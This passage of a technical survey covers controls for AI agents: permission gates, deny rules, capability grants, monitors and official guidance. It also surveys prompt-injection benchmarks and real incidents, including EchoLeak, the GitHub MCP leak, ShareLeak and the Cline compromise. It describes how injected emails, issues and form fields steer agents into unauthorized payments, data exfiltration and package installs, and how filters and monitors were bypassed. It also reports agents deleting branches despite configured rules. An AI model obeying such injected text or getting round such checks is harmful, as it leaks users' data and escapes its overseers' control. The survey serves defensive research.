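Human approvers have information that the gate lacks, such as whether the company really has a new supplier. The approval screen still has to show the payee, the amount and the source of the account number, because an employee who sees only "Allow `pay_invoice`?" can approve the use of the tool but can't judge the specific payment. People who have to approve too many requests may also stop reading them.

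### Permission modes and deny rules in coding agents

Coding agents often combine several kinds of gate. OpenAI's Codex, for example, has policy rules, a model that reviews approval requests, and an operating-system sandbox. But Barbaste and colleagues found that Mini-SWE-Agent, the simplest of the eleven systems they examined, limits only cost and the number of steps.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes how several controls fit together. Rules allow or refuse particular tools and commands, and a permission mode sets how much the agent may do without asking. A checker decides whether a command can run immediately or needs a person's approval. A sandbox limits what the command can reach while it runs.

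The parts of a policy can conflict, for example if one rule allows a command and another forbids it. Joshi's catalogue therefore requires the host to decide refusals first, and to approve a shell command only if it has worked out exactly what the command means. This is hard because one line of shell code can combine several commands or compute part of a command as it runs. Joshi lists both requirements as unresolved in Crewroom, Joshi's own host. In a self-assessment against 30 such items, Crewroom met 11 and failed 14, and Joshi did not test the other five. Crewroom is only one developer's product, but Joshi had good reason to get these items right.

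### When the rules miss the effect

A gate that filters calls by name has the same weakness as a shortened tool menu. It can apply every rule correctly and still allow a different call that has the same effect as a blocked one.

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes a case from fluid dynamics. A coding agent works on a program that includes confidential scientific models. The compiler has to read those files to build the program, but their text must not reach the agent's model, because whatever the model reads leaves the machine. Roy listed fifteen ways in which the text could reach the model and worked out which protections applied to each:

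| Protection that covers the route | Routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

Roy derived most of these entries from documentation and the known behaviour of shells, and observed refusals on only two routes. The counts describe one deployment and do not measure how often an attack would succeed. More generally, a rule about a command's text does not control which files the command opens, and a rule about a path does not specify which program may read it.

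Adding rules helped less and less. Over five weeks, Roy's deny list grew from 14 rules to 586, although it protected the same two locations. The last revision added 30 rules but no new command names. It extended existing protection from a directory to a file that the earlier rules had missed. Matching on commands also blocked too much. Of 64 refusals over seven weeks, 54 stopped a whole chain of commands because one of them matched a rule.

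Separating files by user account or file mount avoids the need to list commands. If the confidential files belong to another user account, or if the builder leaves them out of the agent's container, the operating system stops every program that runs with the agent's authority from accessing them. Roy's container did not protect the files because they were inside the project directory that it shared with the agent.

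The drawback is that a compiler started by the agent cannot read the files either. Roy suggests a trusted broker that runs under the second account, builds the code revision the agent sends, and returns a filtered result. Error messages in that result may quote confidential lines, but if the broker reports only that the build failed, the agent lacks the information it needs to fix the code. Separation replaces a long list of commands with a single channel that the builder still has to filter.

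For payments, a similar approach would be to put the check in the payment service and give only that service the bank token. Every payment would then pass through the check, regardless of which tool or script requested it.

Configured rules sometimes fail even for the calls they name. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public problem reports about the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one, a developer wrote rules to stop Gemini CLI from deleting branches of a code repository. The tool listed 14 such rules as active but did not enforce them for shell commands, and the agent deleted a branch twice. In another, a Codex user had hidden certain environment variables from the agent's shell, but a cached copy of the environment restored them.

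In only three of the 30 episodes did a control fail even though the user had understood it correctly. In 17, the control worked as designed, but the user could not tell what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. One Claude Code user lost project permissions for three days because a "demo mode" had silently disabled them. In Codex's desktop app, by contrast, a hidden setting overrode the one users could see and blocked deletions they had authorized. Yan chose well-documented cases and coded them alone, so the counts cannot show how common such failures are. The cases suggest that a list of active rules is poor evidence of protection, and that a builder should test whether each rule stops a call.

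### What no single-run monitor can detect

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves that some violations would escape the gate even if every call passed through it and every rule fired. The paper's example is a scheduling assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but whose choices must not depend on why the user is busy.

In two runs with the same free slots, the assistant offers slot 10 when the user has an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when the meeting is a confidential interview. Both offers are acceptable because both slots are free. But if the reason for the meeting determined the choice, the offer reveals something about that reason, and nobody can detect this by checking either run alone.

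The formal version describes a run t in three parts: low(t) is the request and other ordinary inputs, hi(t) is the sensitive context, and obs(t) is what the assistant discloses. The function D picks out the context that the disclosure may depend on, which here is the free and busy times. The function α picks out the part of the disclosure that the policy covers, such as the slots offered. A set of runs satisfies the policy if, for every two runs t and t′ in it:

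low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) ⇒ α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

The theorem concerns monitors that examine one run at a time. If such a monitor never raises a false alarm under this policy, it never detects a violation either. The proof is short:

1. A set with only one run always satisfies the policy, because the run can only be compared with itself.
2. Every run is therefore compliant when taken alone.
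3. A monitor that never flags a compliant run can never flag any run.

The result holds for any monitor, even a very strong language model. It follows almost directly from the definitions, since any alarm about a single run counts as false. A second theorem, for agents that choose partly at random, is more informative. For any single offer a monitor might observe, Pandey and colleagues construct two agents that could both have made it, one that ignores the confidential reason and one that uses it. The monitor receives the same evidence in both cases, so its decision is wrong for one of the agents.

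A builder who wants to detect such violations has three options: accept false alarms, test the agent offline in matched situations, or compare runs while the agent is in use. Comparing runs gives only statistical evidence if the agent chooses at random. Pandey and colleagues also assessed six existing protections from their published designs, without running them. None of the six compares runs. They credit CaMeL with covering five of eight kinds of violation, the two strongest designs with seven, and per-tool human approval with none. The score for human approval seems harsh, because the person approving a call often knows what the task is.

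They then asked nine language models to judge the steps of the calendar example, using ten versions of the scenario three times each. Eight of the models never blocked a step. Kimi-K2.6 blocked something in 3 of the 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 harmless trials. All nine models always blocked an obvious injected instruction to forward data, so they were not approving everything. When given both runs together, eight models identified the problem in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. The models had missed the problem earlier because they lacked the second run, rather than because they were weak judges.

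A live test examined a different kind of violation, one that a single-run monitor can catch. Each disclosure from a calendar was acceptable, but together they exceeded what the user had consented to. An agent using the Qwen3-30B model went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented all of the violations and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent using Gemma-4 never went over the limit, even without a guard. A running total could also turn ScopeGate's payment ceiling into a limit on everything the assistant spends.

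To test how often a real agent leaks information through its choices, Pandey and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 through 80 episodes of the scheduling task. They found no leaks, which puts the rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a leak, but it had picked up only a difference in wording. The assistant had offered the same slots in both situations.

Omission can escape the theorem if it removes the confidential details. If the host gives the assistant only the free and busy times, the assistant's choice cannot depend on a reason it never received. Pandey and colleagues place this kind of prevention outside their result because it changes what the agent knows instead of what a monitor checks. Taking away a tool would not help here, since the assistant needs to read the calendar and send a proposal. The builder has to keep the confidential details out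 of the calendar data and out of any emails and files the assistant can read. That is possible when the task is to find a free hour, but if the user asks the assistant to move the less important meetings, it needs to know what the meetings are about.

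## Grants that a policy issues, narrows and withdraws

A gate such as ScopeGate leaves the payment tool within the office assistant's reach and checks each use. A builder can instead start the assistant with no authority to pay. When the assistant needs to make a payment, a policy determines whether to issue a grant that covers that payment and expires soon afterwards. This is still denial by the strict definition, because the issuer is a handle: the assistant can always ask it for a grant. But the assistant has much less usable authority between payments.

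### One payment from request to expiry

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system of this kind. A wrapper around the agent's tools sends each proposed call to a policy engine, which contains no language model. If the call satisfies the policy, the engine issues a signed token. A separate gateway checks the token and forwards the call to the tool.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to pay a supplier and types the account number. The assistant proposes a call to `send_money` and picks a purpose, "pay a bill", from a fixed list. The engine issues a token only if seven conditions hold:

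1. The system has not suspended the agent.
2. The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, here the recipient, come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy permits the stated purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score, which falls after suspicious behaviour, is high enough.
6. The agent already holds a valid token for every prerequisite, such as checking the balance.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others from the same session.

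In the published banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. Before forwarding the call, the gateway checks the token's signature, expiry, revocation status and remaining budget. It also checks that the token matches the agent, action and resource. The token has no field for the recipient or the amount, so the wrapper must send exactly the call that the engine checked.

The third condition is the main protection against prompt injection. The policy's author marks the user's request as trusted and free text from tools as untrusted, and the engine records where each value appeared. It refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted text. This also blocks legitimate account numbers that appear only in an invoice, as does a CaMeL policy that blocks values from email. The fourth condition is weaker because the model supplies the purpose, and a manipulated model can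 supply a permitted one.

A policy can forbid combinations of capabilities, such as access to both private data and an outside channel. A companion program checks the policy for such pairs before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it also found that no agent could delete a customer record, because one rule required a capability that another rule excluded. An agent still has the data it read before a token expired, so preventing leaks requires the host to consider past reads as well as current tokens.

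The system withdraws authority when trust falls. An agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refusal or suspicious result multiplies the score by 0.7. After two such events the agent loses the right to change anything, and after three it loses all its tokens. A normal result closes 1% of the gap to a perfect score. These defaults look harsh on honest mistakes. The banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for a payment, and one refusal lowers the score to 0.56. By the published formula, the agent would then need 79 normal results before it could pay anyone again.

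### Passing on less authority

An agent may hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which then needs some of its authority. Attenuation means that the sub-agent receives a grant that permits less than the original. Suppose a coordinating agent passes payment work down through two others:

| Holder | Action and resource | Calls allowed | Expires after | Further hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Send money from the company account | 3 | 60 seconds | 2 |
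| Payments agent | Same | 2 | 45 seconds | 1 |
| Invoice agent | Same | 1 | 30 seconds | 0 |

Each grant permits a subset of what the one above it permits. In AgentCap, a new grant (marked with primes) has to satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Here, a is the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further hand-overs. Because d falls at every step, every chain must end. When the invoice agent makes a payment, the gateway follows the chain back to the policy engine and checks each token's signature, limits and revocation status. Revoking the coordinator's token therefore disables the other two.

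The rule requires the action and resource to stay the same, so the coordinator cannot limit the invoice agent to a single supplier. An object capability could do this through a wrapper object that pays only that supplier. The rule also compares each grant only with its parent, so a coordinator with three calls could give three to each of several sub-agents unless the gateway also counts their calls against the coordinator's limit.

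### AgentCap's results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark. They wrote a policy for each setting by hand, using the tool descriptions and the users' tasks, and froze it before the runs.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
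| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

Despite the zeros, the policies had gaps. The same policies let attacks through when GPT-4o proposed the calls, so GPT-5.4 probably never attempted the calls that would have passed. Some of the attacks that got through aimed only at the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls does not cover. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect or a data field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

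On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed 59.6% of tasks under attack. The comparison gives AgentCap an advantage because its developers wrote its rules, while Progent's model had to write its own. Without attacks, AgentCap lowered the AgentDojo task completion rate by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao did not use the benchmarks to test AgentCap with its parts removed one by one. In a small scripted scenario, they did compare it with a system that had only time limits and call budgets. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls, while the simpler system admitted eight calls before the budget ran out. A short-lived grant can still be misused before it expires. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

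### Limits compiled from the request

AgentCap relies on a standing policy for each application. *ToolFence* instead derives a set of limits from each request before the agent reads any outside text. A separate model receives only the user's request and the host's reviewed tool descriptions. For "pay $100 to BillPay", it produces a capability that allows one call to `send_money` with exactly that recipient and amount. Ordinary code then checks each call against these limits.

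The compiling model assigns each argument one of three rules. The value must match the request or a trusted record, it must come from the output of a named tool, or the agent may choose it freely. The second rule lets a user ask the agent to pay the recipient named on a particular bill. This rule checks only where the value came from, so a forged bill would pass.

The first set of limits may omit a step the task needs, such as searching a drive for an attachment. The agent's blocked call then goes to a second isolated model, which can approve a new capability. After approval, the agent has to propose the call again, and the code rechecks it.

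The developers compared ToolFence with 11 other defences across four benchmarks. The table gives some results for the model Qwen3-max. Each cell lists the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of tasks completed under attack.

| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (injected text) | 21.2%, 55.2% | 0%, 45.2% | 0%, 62.1% |
| Agent Security Bench (injected text and false memories) | 40.2%, 46.3% | 10.4%, 41.2% | 4.2%, 48.4% |
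| MCPTox (false tool descriptions) | 38.1%, 43.4% | 12.3%, 38.1% | 6.1%, 56.2% |
| AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps) | 76.3%, 35.1% | 35.2%, 32.3% | 29.4%, 50.3% |

Without attacks, ToolFence lowered Qwen3-max's task completion rate by 1.3 to 4.3 points. AgentLAB remained difficult for every defence. Its attacks spread instructions over several records until a harmful action looks like a normal part of the job, and the reviewing model may then approve a capability that is too broad.

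An ablation, which removes one part of the system at a time, shows which parts provide security and which help finish tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B on Agent Security Bench, attacks succeeded in 5.1% of trials against the full system. Removing the argument rules raised this rate to 24.0%. Removing the reviewed additions instead barely changed the rate, at 4.8%, but reduced completed tasks from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence.

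Another test added limits one by one and measured the share of unauthorised proposals that each set of rules admitted on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A rule on the tool alone admitted 89.3%. Adding a check on the source of the arguments reduced this to 84.5%, adding a check on the stage of the task reduced it to 45.2%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 6.0%. None of these rules blocked a legitimate proposal. The two large drops are partly due to proposals added to the test that used a grant at the wrong stage or after its permitted uses had run out.

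### Checking effects just before execution

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing a tool before installation can miss an attack. Its example is a mail tool whose code sends whatever text the model writes. In a safe version, the instructions tell the model to use a fixed template. In a malicious version, they tell it to include a password. Both versions have the same code, so a code review cannot tell them apart, but a check of the email's text can.

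Like ToolFence, PACE derives authority from the user's request. Just before a tool runs, PACE freezes the call and lists its effects, including the operation, the resource and whether the change will last. An effect check compares these with what the request authorised. A path check tracks whether secret or untrusted data could have influenced a harmful effect and, if so, proposes to block the call.

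Li and colleagues proved guarantees for a strict version but tested a looser one. If the effect check approves a call that the path check blocked, the tested version can restore it, so the path guarantee may not hold. The tested version can also repair a call and run it without rechecking it.

The tests of PACE covered three models and eight benchmarks, and the reported figures are for the type of attack that worked best. On AgentDojo, PACE cut that attack's success rate from 48.0% to 0% with Qwen, from 99.8% to 5.1% with DeepSeek and from 100% to 8.1% with GPT-5.6. The share of tasks completed fell by less than three percentage points with each model. PACE's worst result was on a version of InjecAgent, where 30.8% of attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6, down from 50.5%.

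These figures cannot be used to rank PACE against ToolFence or AgentCap, because each team used different models, attacks and averages. On AgentDojo, for example, CaMeL stopped every attack in ToolFence's test, but in the PACE test the best attack against it succeeded in 28.1% of trials with DeepSeek and 36.1% with GPT-5.6.

The PACE ablation used 1,167 cases with Qwen. PACE's third component, boundary adaptation, mainly reduces needless refusals. Each cell again shows successful attacks first and completed tasks second.

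| Components in use | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4%, 76.8% | 25.0%, 66.7% |
| Path check | 0%, 13.6% | 0%, 0% |
| Effect check | 0%, 64.6% | 1.7%, 36.7% |
| Boundary adaptation | 33.3%, 76.8% | 23.3%, 66.7% |
| All three | 0%, 67.2% | 0%, 33.3% |

The path check alone made the agent nearly useless, presumably because most useful actions depend on something the agent has read. The effect check provided most of the security with less loss of usefulness. But on MCPTox, the effect check alone raised the refusal rate from 42.2% to 99.3%, and adding boundary adaptation lowered the rate to 1.6%. On AgentDyn, which tests agents that must change their plans as they work, the full system halved the number of completed tasks. On the whole AgentDyn benchmark, however, the loss with Qwen was under three points, so the result depends heavily on which tasks are included.

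Li and colleagues also ran a small search for attacks that adapt to the defence. It succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with PACE, though zero successes in 30 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11.4%. All 30 targets were outside what the user had authorised, so the test does not cover misuse of a valid grant.

### When an agent lacks a permission

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) focuses on what happens after a system finds that a permission is missing. Each permission pairs an action with a resource, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. In a demonstration, an agent with this permission could not read July or add an event on 29 June. The user later allowed it to book one particular flight. It made the booking but could not read the user's credit card until the user granted that as well.

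The system offers four modes for a missing permission:

- Ask: the agent asks the user for the permission.
- Skip: the agent suggests a way to avoid the restricted resource, or asks how to proceed.
- Infer: a model drafts the permission, and the user approves or rejects it.
- YOLO: a model drafts the permission and the system applies it, after which the agent tries again.

Sharma and Grossman consider Ask and Skip the most secure modes if users create the permissions by hand. They describe YOLO as "not secure at all" apart from the log it leaves. In that mode, the agent obtains permission for a forbidden action by attempting it, so if an injected instruction leads it to attempt a payment, the payment is permitted. Infer keeps a person in charge, but an attacker may influence the draft that the person reads.

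A model can safely propose wider authority if the attacker cannot influence whoever or whatever decides on the proposal. In Progent, for example, a person reviews each expansion. ToolFence leaves the decision to a separate model, which protects less well when the proposal contains a story that an attacker has carefully prepared.

### Where these designs fail

Each of these systems enforces its policy even when the policy is wrong. In ToolFence's test of grant limits, all five unauthorised proposals that passed every check came from one task. The request in that task said the attacker's account belonged to the user's "new landlord", so the system treated the account as authorised. In AC4A, each application must specify which permissions a call needs. If a calendar wrongly lists only January for a call that also reads February, an agent with permission for only January can read February too.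 On web pages, the agent can still see any element that nobody has mapped to a permission.

The issuer is another weak point. AgentCap's gateway can verify a token's signature without contacting the policy engine, so anyone who stole the signing key could create tokens that the gateway would accept. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that the key, engine, wrapper and gateway are secure, and that no call can bypass them. That last assumption would fail if the agent had a shell and a bank token were stored in an environment variable.

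Grants can also outlast their purpose. AC4A's permissions remain until someone removes them, so a user who lets an agent edit one calendar event may also have let it delete another event on the same day. Removing a permission does not always block the action, because an overlapping one may still allow it. ToolFence stores the general form of an approved capability for later sessions, without the account numbers or amounts. This reduces the number of reviews, but one careless approval could affect many tasks.

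*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five other national agencies, describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that checks its permissions once, at start-up, and reuses the result. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent still relies on the old approval and performs account changes that should have required a new check.

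### What official guidance recommends

The agencies, which also include those of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommend narrow and temporary authority in some detail:

- Agents should receive only the resources, operations and time that a task needs.
- Credentials should expire when the job ends, and extra rights should end with the sub-task that required them.
- A central policy service should check authorisation for every request.
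- Agents must not change their own privileges, and any delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what.
- Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

This advice matches much of AgentCap's design, including its falling trust scores. But the guidance supports the advice with invented scenarios, not measurements. ASD's ACSC and its partners also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out an assistant that pays invoices, however narrow its grants.

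OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes tool misuse and the abuse of identity and privilege in its top ten risks for AI agents. To counter identity and privilege abuse, OWASP recommends short-lived credentials, permissions limited to the task, a policy check on every action and a separate identity for each agent, according to a summary by the security company Aikido. The identity company Auth0 highlights the list's principle of "least agency", which limits both what an agent can access and how freely it may act without checking back.

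The US standards institute NIST gives similar advice in *Back to the Future*, which warns against permanent keys and broad access and recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. It adds that even a tightly limited agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more authority, so organisations also have to clean up existing credentials. It also warns against sending people too many approval requests. Temporary grants would add to these requests if a person had to issue each one.

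NIST has not yet turned this advice into a finished guideline for agents. It proposed a project in a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The project is still soliciting comments, according to its page at NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre.

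## What prompt injection tests and real breaches show

The cyber agencies illustrated their advice with an invented support agent, but real agents have leaked data and given strangers access to other people's accounts. In most of these cases, the agent used only permissions it had been granted, but text written by someone else determined how it used them.

### Instructions and data in one stream

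Hardy's compiler had two sources of authority and no way to specify which one a request should use. In an agent, the confusion starts earlier, when the model selects what to request. The model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the supplier's email as a single sequence of text, with tags that mark the role of each part. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, describes research which found that models learn to recognise each role by its typical writing style as well as its tags. A model may therefore treat part of an email as the user's instruction if it is written like one.

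In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. An attacker types a fragment of SQL into a field such as a search box, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query, so the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the typed text separate so the database never interprets it as a command.

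In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that language models have no equivalent of the repair for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, nothing inside the model reliably marks that instruction as data.

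David C therefore proposes treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model a builder can only reduce how often injection succeeds and how much damage it does. This has several consequences for design:

- The builder should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call.
- Ordinary code, not the model, should limit what the system does.
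- When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.
- If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the task may not suit a language model.

Dropping privileges this way would be very strict. After reading a supplier's email, the office assistant would have only the supplier's privileges, so it could not pay even a genuine invoice.

David C argues from how models work, gives no measurements, and says only that injection "may never be totally mitigated". The research Schneier describes also leaves open the possibility of a solution, since it predicts a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models achieve "genuine role perception". Neither position gives a builder a reason to rely on the model to resist injection today.

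### Disputes over the comparison

*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data while fetching web pages, accepts the comparison between injection and the confused deputy but distinguishes the two by what is uncertain. In the traditional problem, it is unclear which party the deputy is serving, whereas an injected agent serves its user throughout but it is unclear what the user intended.

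Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, go further and define the two as separate attacks. Let S be the set of sources the system has authenticated, such as a logged-in user, and R the set of permitted accesses. H(a) equals 1 if action a serves the user's objective and 0 if it does not. Then:

Indirect injection: the agent follows an instruction from a source s ∉ S, and H(a) = 0

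Confused deputy: (user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R

A recipe website that tells a cooking assistant to bake at 350°F is an unauthenticated source, but the instruction is not an attack because it serves the user's objective. An email that tells an assistant to send out all customer data is an injection because the source is unauthenticated and the instruction does not serve the user's objective. In an example of a confused deputy, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee is logged in and the request contains no hidden text, but the agent can read the salary database and the employee cannot.

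The two attacks call for different checks. A host that gives the agent only the employee's permissions would refuse the salary request, but it would still allow a payment to the account in a forged invoice, because the employee is allowed to pay invoices.

The formal definitions also have a gap here. In another example from Siu and colleagues, the user asks the agent to buy ingredients, and the recipe website specifies which payment method to use. They call this a violation because only the user should choose the payment method. But their combined formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the user's objective, and they say this purchase does. A forged account number might pass for the same reason. The definitions also rely on idealized functions, which Siu and colleagues do not claim anyone can compute perfectly.

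Quarkslab disagrees with the NCSC more directly. After its demonstration with the medical assistant, it concluded that the confused deputy is an authorization problem, not an AI problem, and that injection is only one way to exploit it. This conclusion fits a tool that has one correct value to check, as in the demonstration, but it fits less well when an assistant has to choose among many suppliers. The disagreement hardly changes what a builder should do, since both Quarkslab and David C put the check outside the model.

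### How often models attempt an injected action

Injected text causes harm only if it reaches the model, the model requests the attacker's action, the host carries it out, and the result benefits the attacker or damages the victim. Most tests measure only the second step. Their "attack success rate" is often the share of trials in which the model requested the attacker's action, with no real money or data at stake.

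In the 27-model test that accompanies ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic counted an attempt when a model issued an unauthorised call or produced a planted marker that served as evidence of one. The test software blocked any real outgoing traffic. Attempt rates averaged 60% for the cheaper models and 19% for the flagships, but individual models varied widely. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-Air made an attempt in every trial, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in 98%. Among the flagships, GLM-5.2 made an attempt in 8.7% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Both groups had outliers with high rates.

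The wording of the injected text made a large difference. In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude instruction with one that presented the same action as a necessary step in the user's task.

| Model | Attempts, crude wording | Attempts, wording that fits the task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32.0% | 52.0% |
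| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24.0% | 4.0% |

Gemma would have looked perfectly safe in a test with only crude attacks. The Spanish result goes the other way, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to know why. Latam-GPT ran in a compressed form and had to write its tool calls as plain text, so it may have failed to produce some of them.

One person wrote all the scenarios in these wording comparisons. Each scenario lasted a single turn, and the injected text always arrived in the same way. The two group means have no confidence intervals. The gap between cheap and flagship models is large enough that it is probably real, but 19% is not a reliable estimate of the rate for a business's own agent.

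Other 2026 tests confirm that results depend heavily on the attack. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the team tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, yet the best AgentDojo attack in the PACE tests always succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.6. The newer model is unlikely to be so much worse, so the attacks and set-ups probably account for most of the difference. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can try other wordings.

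Even a low rate adds up if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose a model attempts the action in 8.7% of cases, as GLM-5.2 did, and an attacker sends ten emails. If each had an independent chance, the probability of at least one attempt would be:

1 − (1 − 0.087)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a model that ignores one email will probably ignore a near copy. But sending email costs almost nothing, and an attacker may need only one success.

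An attempt rate can also overstate the danger. Mellafe Zuvic built a copy of a payment agent that worked over WhatsApp and gave it a false but plausible request from the finance department. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-Air each requested the unauthorised payout in all ten trials, but ScopeGate blocked every request, so no money would have moved. Benchmarks can also count harmless outcomes as failures, as with TACIT's one recorded failure on AgentDojo.

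### Three demonstrations on real products

Researchers found the next three flaws in products that companies were already using. They showed that each flaw could let private data leak, but the disclosures do not identify any victims.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's mailbox, files and chat history. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that an outsider could exploit it just by sending the employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer the employee's question, the instructions could make it put confidential material into its answer in a form that sent the material to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

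Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot had no power to send email. The data left because the chat window automatically loaded outside content while displaying the answer. The same gap exists in the assistant that has no payment tool but can write to a program that pays invoices. Microsoft had three relevant checks: a classifier for injected text, a filter for outside links, and a list of approved web domains. The researchers got past all of them. The domain list failed because one approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request, which made that service a second confused deputy.

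Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and said no customers had been affected. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, but Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Similar flaws have appeared since. TechRadar reported on SearchLeak, a June 2026 chain of three Copilot flaws that needed one click from the user. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another that Microsoft patched in August.

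Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a developer's agent connected to GitHub's official tool server. The researchers set up an account with public and private code repositories and posted an issue (a public bug report) containing an injected instruction. When the user asked the agent to look at open issues, it read the private repositories and published details from them in the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad. The agent used Claude 4 Opus, then a new model. The desktop program asked for approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow".

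The token covered both kinds of repository, so a check on the user's permissions would have allowed every one of these calls. Invariant Labs therefore called this a problem with the design of the whole agent and said GitHub could not solve it alone.

GitHub has since added several protections. In August, GitHub (2025) began checking for credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories. This check would probably have missed the demonstration, because a salary is not a credential. In December, GitHub (2025) let users enable individual tools, began removing hidden text from issues, and added an optional "lockdown mode" that withholds content written by people who lack permission to change the repository. By January, the server also hid tools that an older type of token did not cover (GitHub, 2026). For a newer type, it showed every tool and relied on GitHub's API to refuse calls the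 token did not permit, so the type of token determined whether the server used omission or denial.

Lockdown mode is the most relevant of these protections because it keeps the attacker's text away from the model. But it depends on correctly identifying who may change a repository. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a flaw in which the server could store the result of this check for one user and reuse it for another, so it might pass an outsider's text to the model.

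Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, had a flaw that the security company Capsule named ShareLeak. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* reports that an attacker's text in a form field overrode the agent's instructions and sent data out through a connected email action, and that the defences detected the leak but didn't block it. Capsule reported the flaw in November 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. MITRE's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, *CVE-2026-21520*, classes it as command injection, a family of flaws that David C thinks does not include prompt injection.

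Accounts differ on how well the patch worked. Claw Times (2026) reports that it did not fully prevent data from leaving, while SC Media (2026) says it closed one path but did not fix the confused deputy problem. The second account seems more likely, but neither outlet gives a test that shows which is right. Capsule found a related flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce. Salesforce fixed the reported scenario and made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions.

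### Two completed breaches

In January 2026 an attacker used prompt injection to compromise Cline, an AI coding assistant. According to astral100, a personal blog, Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports, and anyone on GitHub could start the agent by submitting one. The attacker's report contained an instruction to install a software package, and the agent followed it with the project's own authority. After further exploits, the attacker published a malicious update under Cline's name that installed OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, on about 4,000 developers' machines without their consent.

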